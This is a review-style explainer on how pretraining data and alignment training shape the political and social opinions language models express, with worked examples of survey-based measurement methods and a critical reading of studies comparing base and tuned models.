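# How pretraining and alignment training shift the opinions language models express

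## How language models are trained and how their opinions are measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models, and people ask them questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether abortion should be legal or how many immigrants a country should admit. The replies often favor one side, and researchers disagree about why. Some attribute this to the text the model first learned from, and some to the later training that turned it into an assistant. Others think the later training mainly changes the manner of answering.

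### Pretraining and the base model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, and it produces a base model. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody labels the text as right or wrong, and it includes writing on both sides of disputes.

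The Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models along with the finished ones, so they give an idea of the scale of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material and a short stage on long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and everything afterwards took about nine days. The carefully chosen material deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, so even the "base" model had been trained on some text of the kind used in later training. Comparing base and finished models may therefore understate the effect of such text.

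A base model continues text and does not reliably reply to it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida that year, an executive order, and the day of the week on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, built from Llama 3.1 by further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops. If asked for the capital of France, a base model may produce more questions about capitals, since lists of quiz questions are common on the web.

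To measure a language model's opinions, the researcher has to lay out the text so that the most likely continuation is an answer. The measured opinion can therefore depend partly on the layout.

### Post-training

Post-training, also called "alignment training", covers everything that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers often label the resulting tuned model "chat" or "instruct".

Alignment training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts together with answers worth imitating, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token, much as in pretraining. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training process later models followed, used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Recent datasets are far larger, and other models wrote much of their content. Olmo 3 Instruct trained on about 2.2 million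 examples, some of which came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The new model learns to reproduce any opinions in those answers along with their format.

Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between answers instead of example answers. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score meant to predict what raters would prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the language model directly to make the preferred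 answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In both methods, the training signal applies to the whole answer and, unlike in SFT, includes examples of what to avoid. If raters favour answers that share their politics, or answers that take no side, the model can learn that preference even if nobody wrote it down. The rater can also be a language model; part of Olmo 3's preference data came from a GPT model acting as judge.

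The newest common stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An ordinary program scores the model's answers, for example by running software tests or comparing them with known solutions, as Verma explains in *What Broke & Why* (2026). *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a recipe that used school and competition mathematics, plus instructions for which a program can check compliance. No program can mark an answer on abortion as correct, so one would expect this stage to affect opinions only indirectly. However, Ettinger and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning to general conversation, where no such check exists.

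Developers also vary the stages and their order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages of several open models, including Apertus 1.5, which goes through reinforcement learning before DPO, and a version of Olmo 3 that skips SFT. According to Lambert, the leading commercial models go through many rounds of training whose details their makers have not published. Outside researchers can isolate the effect of a stage only by running it themselves or by comparing checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before and after it, if the developer has released them. Most stage-by-stage findings therefore concern open models of modest size.

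### What counts as an opinion

In this literature, "opinion" describes a model's output and implies nothing about belief or conviction. A model has an opinion on gun laws if its answers favour one position more often, or with higher probability, than another. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) say in a footnote to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that they do not regard language models as having opinions of their own, and that they treat the output as reflecting the people involved in a model's design. That attribution goes beyond description, and researchers dispute whether the opinions come from the designers, the raters or the people who wrote the pretraining text.

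### Reading opinions from token probabilities

The most common way to measure a model's opinions is to ask it questions from opinion polls. Santurkar and colleagues built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in polls by the Pew Research Center, an American survey organisation. They used it to compare the answers of nine models with those of the US public and 60 groups within it.

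The prompt gives the question, lists the options by letter and ends with the word "Answer:". The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researcher keeps only the probabilities of the option letters, sets aside any option to refuse and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The result is the model's opinion distribution. For people, the opinion distribution is the share of respondents who chose each option.

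Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to A, 0.15 to B, 0.10 to C and 0.05 to D. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.50, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.08. The method discards the other 0.40, which was on tokens that are not option letters. This may matter little for a base model. But a tuned model may be likely to begin with "Sure" or an explanation that it cannot take a position, which leaves only the remaining probability for the letters.

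Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six tuned models 414 OpinionQA questions and compared the most likely first letter with the answer the model went on to write. The two disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, a figure that fell to 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained much, but not all, of the disagreement. In one test, the prompt included "C" as a sample answer to show the format. "C" was then the largest Llama 2 model's most likely first letter about 85% of the time, while its written answers were more evenly spread. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that where the two methods disagree, the written answers change less when the question is reworded.

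The letters that label the answer options can also bias responses. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, and all of them showed a substantial bias towards whichever option was labelled "A". Tuning did not remove the bias. Averaging over different orders of the options corrects for it but requires many more queries.

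### Classifying free answers

Researchers can instead let the model write an answer and then judge it. For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) assembled 550 questions on 11 topics, including "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model wrote five answers per question. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified each answer as supporting, neutral towards or opposing the topic. The stance has to be judged in relation to the topic because an answer that says yes to closing the gates opposes immigration.

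GPT-4o gives each answer a probability for each of the three labels, and the researchers average these over the five answers and then over all questions on the topic. If GPT-4o were certain that two answers supported immigration and three were neutral, the question would score 0.4 support, 0.6 neutral and 0 oppose. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. That is accurate enough to measure large shifts, but changes of a few percentage points are less reliable, particularly if the classifier's errors tend to favor one side.

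Open-ended answers are closer to what users see, and they can show neutrality, which a forced choice between options suppresses. But there are few human answers to compare them with, because pollsters seldom ask people for short essays. Base models are also hard to test this way. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" after the question to get them to answer at all.

Other methods fall between these two, such as asking the model to write out the percentage of people who would choose each option. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight methods on tuned models that had to answer as particular American or German respondents. They repeated the questions with the options reversed or relabelled and measured how consistent the answers were, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the larger models, consistency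 reached 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.76 with classified free answers. Because the models were answering as other people, these results may not apply to a model's default opinions. Still, if a base model and its tuned version differ when measured by first tokens alone, tuning may have changed the model's opinion or only how it starts a sentence.

### The match score

Santurkar and colleagues measure how close a model's opinion distribution is to a human group's using the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work here is the share of probability moved times the number of options it moves. The distance therefore depends on the order of the answers. If every respondent said "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is nearer than one that always answers "not at all", whereas a measure that ignores order would place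 both equally far away.

With N options the greatest possible distance is N − 1, the cost of moving everything from one end of the scale to the other. The match score, which the source papers call "alignment", is therefore:

match score = average over questions of [1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)]

The similarity score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical distributions. Santurkar and colleagues exclude refusals from the calculation and compare them separately. They count a final answer option such as "neither" as the midpoint of the answer scale.

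Take one question with four ordered options, and two models to compare with the human answers.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Distance from humans | Match score | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 1.85 |
| Even model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| Peaked model | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

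To turn the even model's answers into the human ones, 0.15 of the probability has to move from option 2 to option 1, 0.20 from option 3 to option 2, and 0.15 from option 4 to option 3. These add up to 0.50, so the score is 1 − 0.50/3, or about 0.83. For the peaked model, 0.59 has to move from option 1 to option 2, 0.30 from option 2 to option 3, and 0.10 from option 3 to option 4. These add up to 0.99, so the score is 0.67.

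The peaked model picks the most common human answer almost every time, yet it scores worse than a model that expresses no preference. A model that always chose option 2, which only 30% of people chose, would also score higher than the peaked model, at 0.73. A low match score can therefore mean that a model leans away from a group's opinions, or that it gives the group's favourite answer far more often than the group does. Later training could cause either, and the score alone doesn't show which has happened.

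Entropy helps to separate the two because it measures how spread out a distribution is, regardless of which answers it favors. It is the negative sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm. With four options, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one option is certain, to 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. The human answers have an entropy of 1.85 bits, which makes them about as varied as an even choice among 3.6 options. The peaked model has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so it almost always gives the same answer.

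High scores can also mislead, because a model whose answers are evenly spread will look closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. If a second group answered 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the even model would score 0.63 against it, compared with 0.83 for the first group. The model might be taken to "represent" the first group better, although it leans towards neither. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern across the models they tested, and after they corrected for the order of the options, the base models' answers were close to evenly spread. Most of their questions concerned facts such as sex and health insurance, which a model cannot answer about itself, but they report the same pattern on opinion surveys used in earlier work.

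The way a model generates its answers can change the result as much as any of these factors. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put questions from the World Values Survey to four tuned models and measured the average squared difference from human answers. When a Mistral model wrote out its reasoning and its answers were randomly sampled, its distance from Americans was 0.022, about the gap between two Western countries. When the model was given the same prompts but always chose the most probable next token, the distance was 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran. But in the setting with the smaller distance, the correlations between the model's answers to different questions across repeated runs resembled those of Americans much less than any two countries' correlations resemble each other. A score averaged question by question,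 such as the match score, cannot detect this difference.

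## What surveys show when base and tuned models are compared

On OpinionQA, the poll-based test described above, OpenAI's most heavily tuned model resembled liberal, educated and well-off Americans more than other Americans, while OpenAI's base models did not. Later comparisons mostly find a difference in the same direction but disagree about its size. There is also a good case that the base models were answering almost at random.

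### The OpinionQA results

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models. Four were base models (OpenAI's ada and davinci, and AI21 Labs' j1-grande and j1-jumbo). The other five had gone through further training (OpenAI's text-ada-001 and text-davinci-001, 002 and 003, and AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta). The main test gave the models no hint about whose views to express. A later section covers a separate test that asked the models to answer as members of particular groups.

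These are the match scores for six of the models, with selected groups of Americans by ideology and family income:

| Model | Very conservative | Moderate | Liberal | Very liberal | Under $30,000 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.768 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.697 | 0.716 | 0.715 | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.734 | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.761 | 0.758 | 0.764 |
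| text-davinci-003 | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.711 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| j1-grande (base) | 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.794 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.790 |

The base model davinci matches moderates best, and it matches low earners better than high earners. Text-davinci-003 matches liberals best and the very conservative worst, and it matches high earners better than low earners. The order also reverses by education. Davinci scores 0.801 with people who did not finish high school and 0.775 with postgraduates, while text-davinci-003 scores 0.684 and 0.716.

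text-davinci-003 is further than davinci from every group in the table, including liberals (0.721 against 0.774). The score fell by 0.053 for liberals and by 0.111 for the very conservative, so the "liberal lean" here is a smaller loss of fit with liberals than with everyone else.

The gaps between groups are also small. Text-davinci-003 scores 0.050 higher with very liberal respondents than with very conservative ones. On a question with four options, that difference equals 0.15 of the distance between two neighbouring answers, such as "a great deal" and "a fair amount". More strikingly, all 60 groups were closer to overall US opinion than any of the nine models was.

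Much of the fall in the match score came from text-davinci-003 putting more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option for most questions, like the peaked model in the worked example above. To see which groups' top answers it was choosing, Santurkar and colleagues replaced each group's real opinion distribution with one that put nearly all the weight on the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to these modified distributions for liberals and moderates. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, higher than any real group of Democrats would give him.

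The lean also varied by subject. On religion, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best. Santurkar and colleagues measured each model's consistency, meaning how often the group it matched best overall was also its best match on a given topic. The tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.575, hardly higher than the 0.562 of the base model davinci.

Davinci and text-davinci-003 are not a strict before-and-after pair, either. Text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI built on code-davinci-002 rather than davinci. Some of the difference between the first and last OpenAI rows may therefore come from differences in the underlying models' training data.

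The AI21 models offer a cleaner comparison because j1-grande-v2-beta is a tuned version of j1-grande, although Santurkar and colleagues warn that j1-grande may itself have had some instruction training. They describe the tuned AI21 model as similar to the base models, and it still matches moderates and low earners best. But it moved slightly in the same direction as OpenAI's. Its score with the very conservative fell by 0.027, and its score with the very liberal rose by 0.002. This relative shift is about half the one between davinci and text-davinci-003. Post-training at both companies was therefore accompanied by a relative shift to the left, but at AI21 it caused almost none of the concentration that would lower the overall score.

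Santurkar and colleagues also compare their results with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022), which used contentious questions written by language models. By their account, it too found that models trained on human feedback often lean left, with strong views on gun rights among the examples, which is useful support from a different set of questions. However, Perez and colleagues compared models with the dominant view of each political camp, and a model can match that view without reproducing the spread of views within the camp. For example, text-davinci-003 appears very liberal when judged by the dominant view, but it poorly matches the range of opinions that liberals actually hold.

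### Were the base models answering at random?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that the base models' answers express almost no opinion, and that the models seemed to match certain groups only because the models' answers were spread evenly across the options. When the Pew respondents are grouped by income, ideology or religion, the groups with the most even answers are people on low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues found that all the base models matched these same groups best. When respondents are grouped by age or marital status, people over 65 and the widowed have the least even answers, and in OpinionQA they are among the groups that every model represents poorly.

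The content of the census questions had little effect on the base models' answers. Americans divide almost equally on the question about sex, whereas most answer no when asked whether the person has given birth in the past year. Yet a base model's answers were spread out to about the same degree on both questions. The answer labels had more effect. When the researchers replaced the label "B" with "I", small models switched from favouring "A" to favouring "I", which stands alone at the start of English sentences even more often than "A" does.

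Most Pew questions in OpinionQA include "Refused" as an option, and the four base models gave it between 13% and 21% of the probability. Human respondents chose it 1.5% of the time, and text-davinci-003 gave it 2%. A model that split its probability equally among five answer options would give "Refused" 20%, so the base models are closer to an even split than to the human rate.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the liberal shift after RLHF could also be an artefact of such biases, but their evidence for this is weaker. Before they corrected for the order of the options, three of the largest tuned models they ran on the Pew questions (Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models) did not follow the link between how closely a model matches a group and how evenly that group's answers are spread across the options. They did not retest text-davinci-003, the model with the clearest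 lean, because OpenAI's models were too expensive to run on the Pew questions.

Their explanation also fits that model poorly, because the model's answers are close to certain rather than evenly spread across the options. When a model puts everything on one option, its match with a group depends on how far the group's answers lie from that option. The groups this model matches best are liberals, people earning $100,000 or more, and agnostics, and none of them has the most evenly spread answers in its category.

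Text-davinci-003 could still have been favoring certain answer letters, so Santurkar and colleagues repeated the test with the options in random order. The drop in overall match remained, from 0.804 for davinci to 0.682 for text-davinci-003, and so did the reversal on religion. Davinci matched Protestants (0.799) better than atheists (0.772), while text-davinci-003 matched atheists (0.705) better than Protestants (0.675).

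The objection therefore undermines the description of the base models much more than that of the tuned one. There is little reason to think that davinci expressed the opinions of moderates or of people on low incomes. Text-davinci-003 gave concentrated answers with a tilt, which uneven answering by the groups cannot explain. It is more accurate to say that the later model took definite positions where the earlier one took almost none than to say that training moved a centrist model to the left. Davinci's near-even answers show only that a multiple-choice prompt failed to bring out a political leaning. Pretraining may still have left one, and a base model that writes freely might behave differently.

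### Newer pairs and free answers

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tested 11 models, mostly by letting them answer in their own words. They took 89 political statements from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, and the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. GPT-4 reworded each statement and also wrote a version with the opposite political meaning. The researchers put all three versions to each model in ten ways, such as "Give your opinion on the provided statement", and ran each combination three times, which produced 88,110 answers. They then used a separate model, which they had trained on 1,320 hand-labelled examples, to classify the written answers as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

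For statements on one side of politics, the bias is the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree, leaving out the unrelated ones. The total is:

total bias = (bias on right-wing statements − bias on left-wing statements) / 2

The measure runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with left-wing statements 60% of the time and disagrees 20% of the time, and agrees with right-wing statements 20% of the time and disagrees 50% of the time. Subtracting disagreement from agreement gives biases of 0.4 and −0.3, and the total is (−0.3 − 0.4)/2, or −0.35. A model that agrees with everything has a bias of 1 on both sides and a total of 0, so the measure corrects for a habit of saying yes, which is a real risk with statements of this kind.

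In all three open model families with a base version (Falcon, Llama and Mistral), the base models scored around zero and the tuned models scored to the left of them. The lean was moderate, with even the most left-leaning models around the middle of the left-wing quadrant and GPT-4 close to the centre. Tuned models also stayed on the left when the researchers changed how they asked the questions, which is better evidence of a lean than the result of a single prompt.

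The zero for the base models is harder to interpret. It could mean balanced answers, random ones, or leans that cancel out across prompts, and the last certainly happened. The base version of Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left when asked to give its opinion, but strongly right when the prompt was "Please respond to the provided statement". Faulborn and colleagues report large statistical uncertainty for the base models, whose answers were often of poor quality. They also discarded about a third of all answers because the classifier was less than 90% confident about them. The objection that answers are nearly random therefore applies to free answers as well, though again more to the base models than to the tuned ones.

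The opinions measured in tuned models depend on which questions are asked. GPT-3.5 looked more left-wing on the Political Compass Test than on the World Values Survey. It could also give both left-wing and right-wing answers on the same subject. It agreed that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, but also that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. A different mix of such statements would have changed its score.

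*Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 12 established scales of political attitudes. The tuned model was 11% more liberal on average, with each difference measured as a percentage of the scale's range. Seven scales moved in the liberal direction, four moved the other way and one did not change. Most of the average shift came from one scale, on sexism, which moved by 95%. Without it, the average shift is about 3%.

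The sexism result may reflect the base model's way of answering more than its views. The model strongly agreed with every item on that scale, including "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men". It also scored near the top of a right-wing authoritarianism scale, yet it got the most liberal score possible on a ten-question index from Pew. A strong tendency to agree with statements would produce the first two results, but the Pew index asks respondents to choose between two positions rather than agree or disagree. The tuned model disagreed with all the sexism items, which is a real change in what a user would read. But the 11%, as a measure of how far training moved the model's politics, depends heavily on a base score that may be an artefact.

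Neuman and colleagues also asked seven commercial assistants to estimate how much fine-tuning had affected their answers, and the average estimate was again 11%. This agreement is weak evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, models have no internal record of what each stage of training contributed.

### Small effects and reversals on single questions

Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, found a way to get usable answers from base models. Their prompt contains a real Swiss politician's yes-or-no answers to 60 political questions, and the model has to predict the politician's answer to one more. After so many examples, even a base model continues with "yes" or "no". Without them, both words were usually missing from its ten most likely next tokens.

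The researchers repeated this for 192 members of the Swiss parliament and seven target questions. The bias score is the average probability the model gives to "yes" minus the share of politicians who said yes, in percentage points. A positive score means the model overestimates agreement with the statement.

| Subject of the statement | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | Llama 3.1 70B, base | Llama 3.1 70B, tuned |
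|---|---|---|---|---|
| The innocent need not fear state security | 12.3 | 31.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| Free market | 6.9 | −6.9 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Redistribution | 9.5 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Best for a child if one parent stays home | 17.7 | −28.9 | 21.0 | −26.5 |
| Digitalisation offers more opportunity than risk | −26.8 | −73.1 | −23.5 | 0.9 |
| Punishing criminals matters more than reintegration | −3.6 | −26.4 | −2.9 | −18.8 |
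| Environment | 13.1 | 30.6 | 4.5 | 10.8 |
| Average size, ignoring sign | 12.8 | 28.7 | 9.2 | 9.4 |

For the 70B model, tuning hardly changed the average size of the bias, and scores on four of the seven questions moved by fewer than ten points. But the bias on stay-at-home parenting reversed, and the one on digitalisation nearly disappeared. The smaller model changed more, and its average bias more than doubled. On a scale from liberal to conservative, the Llama models showed no systematic lean, while GPT-3.5, which has no public base version, was mostly liberal. Haller and colleagues also tested a pair of OLMo models, but the base version answered "no" to everything, so its scores are weak evidence of political bias.

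On the parenting question, the bias score changed sign between the base and tuned models for both sizes of Llama. About 30% of the politicians agreed with the statement. Adding the bias scores to that share gives average predictions of roughly 48% and 51% agreement for the two base models, and 1% and 3% for the tuned ones. The base models were again close to an even split, and the tuned models gave the majority's answer almost every time. The apparent reversal of opinion is the same change from even to concentrated answers that separated davinci from text-davinci-003. The majority's answer was also the less traditional one, so the bias score cannot distinguish a liberal lean from a tendency to overstate the majority.

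Many of the smaller shifts in the table may be due to question wording. When the researchers reworded each target question in 50 ways, the tuned 8B model's bias score varied with an average standard deviation of 16.2 points. Its shifts of 14 to 19 points on the free market, the environment and state security are about that size, while its shift of some 47 points on parenting is much larger. A model completing somebody else's questionnaire may also answer differently from one asked directly for a view, and Haller and colleagues accept that low bias with the examples does not rule out bias without them.

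This makes the disagreement with Faulborn and colleagues less sharp than it first appears. In one test, models respond directly to dozens of statements. In the other, they are given a politician's answers, and only seven statements are examined. The tests also cover different generations of models. Llama 3.1 8B is the only pair tested by both Haller and colleagues and Neuman and colleagues, and the two methods give roughly the same result for it. Tuning made large differences on a few subjects, in no uniform political direction. The move to the left is clearer in the older Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral pairs.

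The most recent comparison concerns social judgments rather than policy. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, tested five pairs of base and tuned models from the Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, plus one tuned model on its own. They described invented people and randomly varied details such as gender, religion and occupation. The models rated, for instance, how likely they would be to hire the person or whether a wage was fair. About 500 people per task rated the same kinds of descriptions.

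Tuned models tended to rate members of marginalised groups more favourably, most strongly where the description mentioned gender or race, and sometimes reversed the bias that people showed. Weeber and colleagues attribute this to the models learning socially approved behaviour in post-training, and note that negative biases persist in less explicit tests. This suggests that results from explicit statements may not carry over to tasks where the group is only implied. The higher ratings are compatible with the leftward shift on political questions, since political scales can also move most on explicit statements about women or minorities, as the sexism scale did for Llama. The base models again produced far more invalid answers, often listing several ratings instead of choosing one, even though the largest had 70 billion parameters and the prompt asked for a single number.

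## The view that models inherit their opinions from pretraining text

Base models answer survey questions too erratically for surveys to settle whether pretraining gives them a political leaning. People who think it does argue from the pretraining text instead. If most articles about a carbon tax in that text favour it, a model will most likely continue such an article favourably too, even if nobody intended this. The view also explains why assistants from rival companies lean in similar directions, since they learned from much the same web. On this account, later training teaches a model to answer questions, and the opinions in its answers come from the pretraining text.

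### Further pretraining on partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued pretraining two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on partisan writing. They built six corpora of similar size. Three held news articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and three held Reddit posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums. They used a classifier to remove posts that looked hateful.

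The researchers gave each model the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements yield a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Because RoBERTa fills in missing words rather than writing replies, the researchers gave it the sentence "I … with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and words like "disagree". GPT-2 wrote replies, which another model classified.

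The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. In the most striking case, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03 on a 20-point scale. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the scores to the extremes. Most models trained on text from after Donald Trump took office in January 2017 ended up further from the centre than those trained on earlier text.

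Feng and colleagues then trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. On hate speech against LGBTQ+ people, the versions trained on left-leaning text scored about 90 out of 100, and those trained on right-leaning text scored between 88 and 89. The right-leaning versions did slightly better on hate speech against white people. In a similar test with false news claims, each side's versions were better at catching falsehoods from the other side's media. These differences are small, but they persisted after identical training on a new task, as expected if models inherit their opinions from pretraining text.

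The experiment shows that partisan text can shift the opinions a model expresses. But an ordinary corpus mixes text from both sides, and the experiment added the partisan text after the original pretraining, when it may have had more influence than the same text scattered throughout.

### How far ordinary corpora lean

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political lean of training corpora in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* A 2026 revision covers three base models whose pretraining data do not overlap: Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B. For Olmo 3, it also covers the SFT and DPO data.

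The researchers drew 500,000 documents at random from Dolma 3, Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus, and 200,000 from most of the other datasets. They left out code and mathematics and then discarded anything that was not in English. Two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each document left, right or neutral based on its vocabulary, its positions and what it emphasised or omitted. "Neutral" included text with no political content. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other labelled it left or right, the researchers used the left or right label. If one chose left and the other right, they used Gemma's label.

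Ceron and colleagues tested this labelling on 2,923 American news articles that people had already labelled. The pair of models identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. Its "left" labels were correct 83% of the time, and its "right" labels 80%. On 145 partisan documents from training data, it identified 81% of the left-leaning ones and 89% of the right-leaning ones. Because the models missed a larger share of the left-leaning texts, the researchers note that they may have underestimated the left-leaning share of the training data.

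| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with the model's stances (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 (0.62 to 0.99) |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 (0.59 to 0.98) |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 (0.46 to 0.98) |
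| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (−0.09 to 0.93) |
| SFT data | Olmo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 (0.80 to 0.99) |
| DPO data | Olmo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 (0.67 to 0.99) |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. But partisan text is rare, so the ratios are sensitive to errors on neutral documents. If the models wrongly labelled just 1% of the neutral documents in Dolma 3 as partisan, those errors would make up almost a sixth of all documents labelled partisan. The 145 test documents included no neutral ones, so that test didn't measure how often this happens. In the news test, wrong "left" and wrong "right" labels were about equally common. Evenly split errors would pull the ratios towards 1, so they are more likely to make the lean look smaller than to create it.

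As a second check, Ceron and colleagues counted partisan documents by the news outlet they came from. In Dolma 3, left-leaning outlets supplied about five times as many as right-leaning ones. Much of that gap could come from the list of outlets, which has 74 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning ones. If every outlet supplied the same number of documents, the ratio would still be 3.7.

### Comparing the text with the answers

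To link the corpora to the models, Ceron and colleagues compared them on eight policy issues: environmental protection, social welfare, a liberal society, an open foreign policy, free-market economics, law and order, spending restraint and limits on migration. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether a document supported or opposed each policy. The stance of a corpus on an issue is then:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

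In RefinedWeb, 2,044 documents supported a liberal society (such as civil rights and gender equality) and 641 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.52. On free-market economics, 397 supported and 1,153 opposed, for a stance of −0.49. Stance is harder to judge on some issues than others. Two people who labelled 200 documents by hand agreed closely on environmental protection (0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) but only moderately on spending restraint (0.48).

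To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, for example that childcare should be free at least three days a week. They worded each statement in six ways, including a negated and a reversed version, and combined each wording with 12 instructions. They ran each combination 30 times, which gave 2,160 answers per statement, and averaged the answers to get a model's stance from −1 to 1 on each of eight issues. The last column of the table gives the correlation between these eight stances and those of the training data.

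The Olmo 3 base model is the best evidence here for inheritance. It already took the same side as the finished versions on every issue, though less strongly, and its stances correlated with its pretraining data at 0.91 to 0.92. Supervised fine-tuning raised the correlation only to 0.96. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and answers is in place before post-training begins. They also point out that most of the models had their weakest stance on law and order, where the documents were closely divided.

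### What the correlations can support

Each correlation is based on eight data points, so the intervals are wide. The interval for the base model contains almost the whole interval for the SFT model, which means the rise from 0.91 to 0.96 could easily be chance. Pythia's correlation was not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers. The other base models also gave weaker and less consistent answers than the tuned models.

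The way the issues are coded also makes a high correlation easy to get. Supporting the policy is the left-wing position on four of the eight issues and the right-wing position on the other four. A corpus and a model that both lean left throughout will therefore correlate strongly, even if they emphasize different issues. Based on the published document counts for RefinedWeb, a hypothetical model that took the left-wing side equally strongly on all eight issues would correlate with that corpus at 0.91. Falcon2, which was trained on RefinedWeb, reached 0.88. The correlations therefore show little more than that the data and the models both lean left.

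These correlations also cannot show that a model's stances came from its own corpus rather than another, because the four pretraining corpora have nearly the same stances, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. Dolma 3 resembles the Pile so closely that a model that correlates at 0.92 with Dolma 3 must correlate at 0.76 or more with the Pile, whether or not it trained on the Pile.

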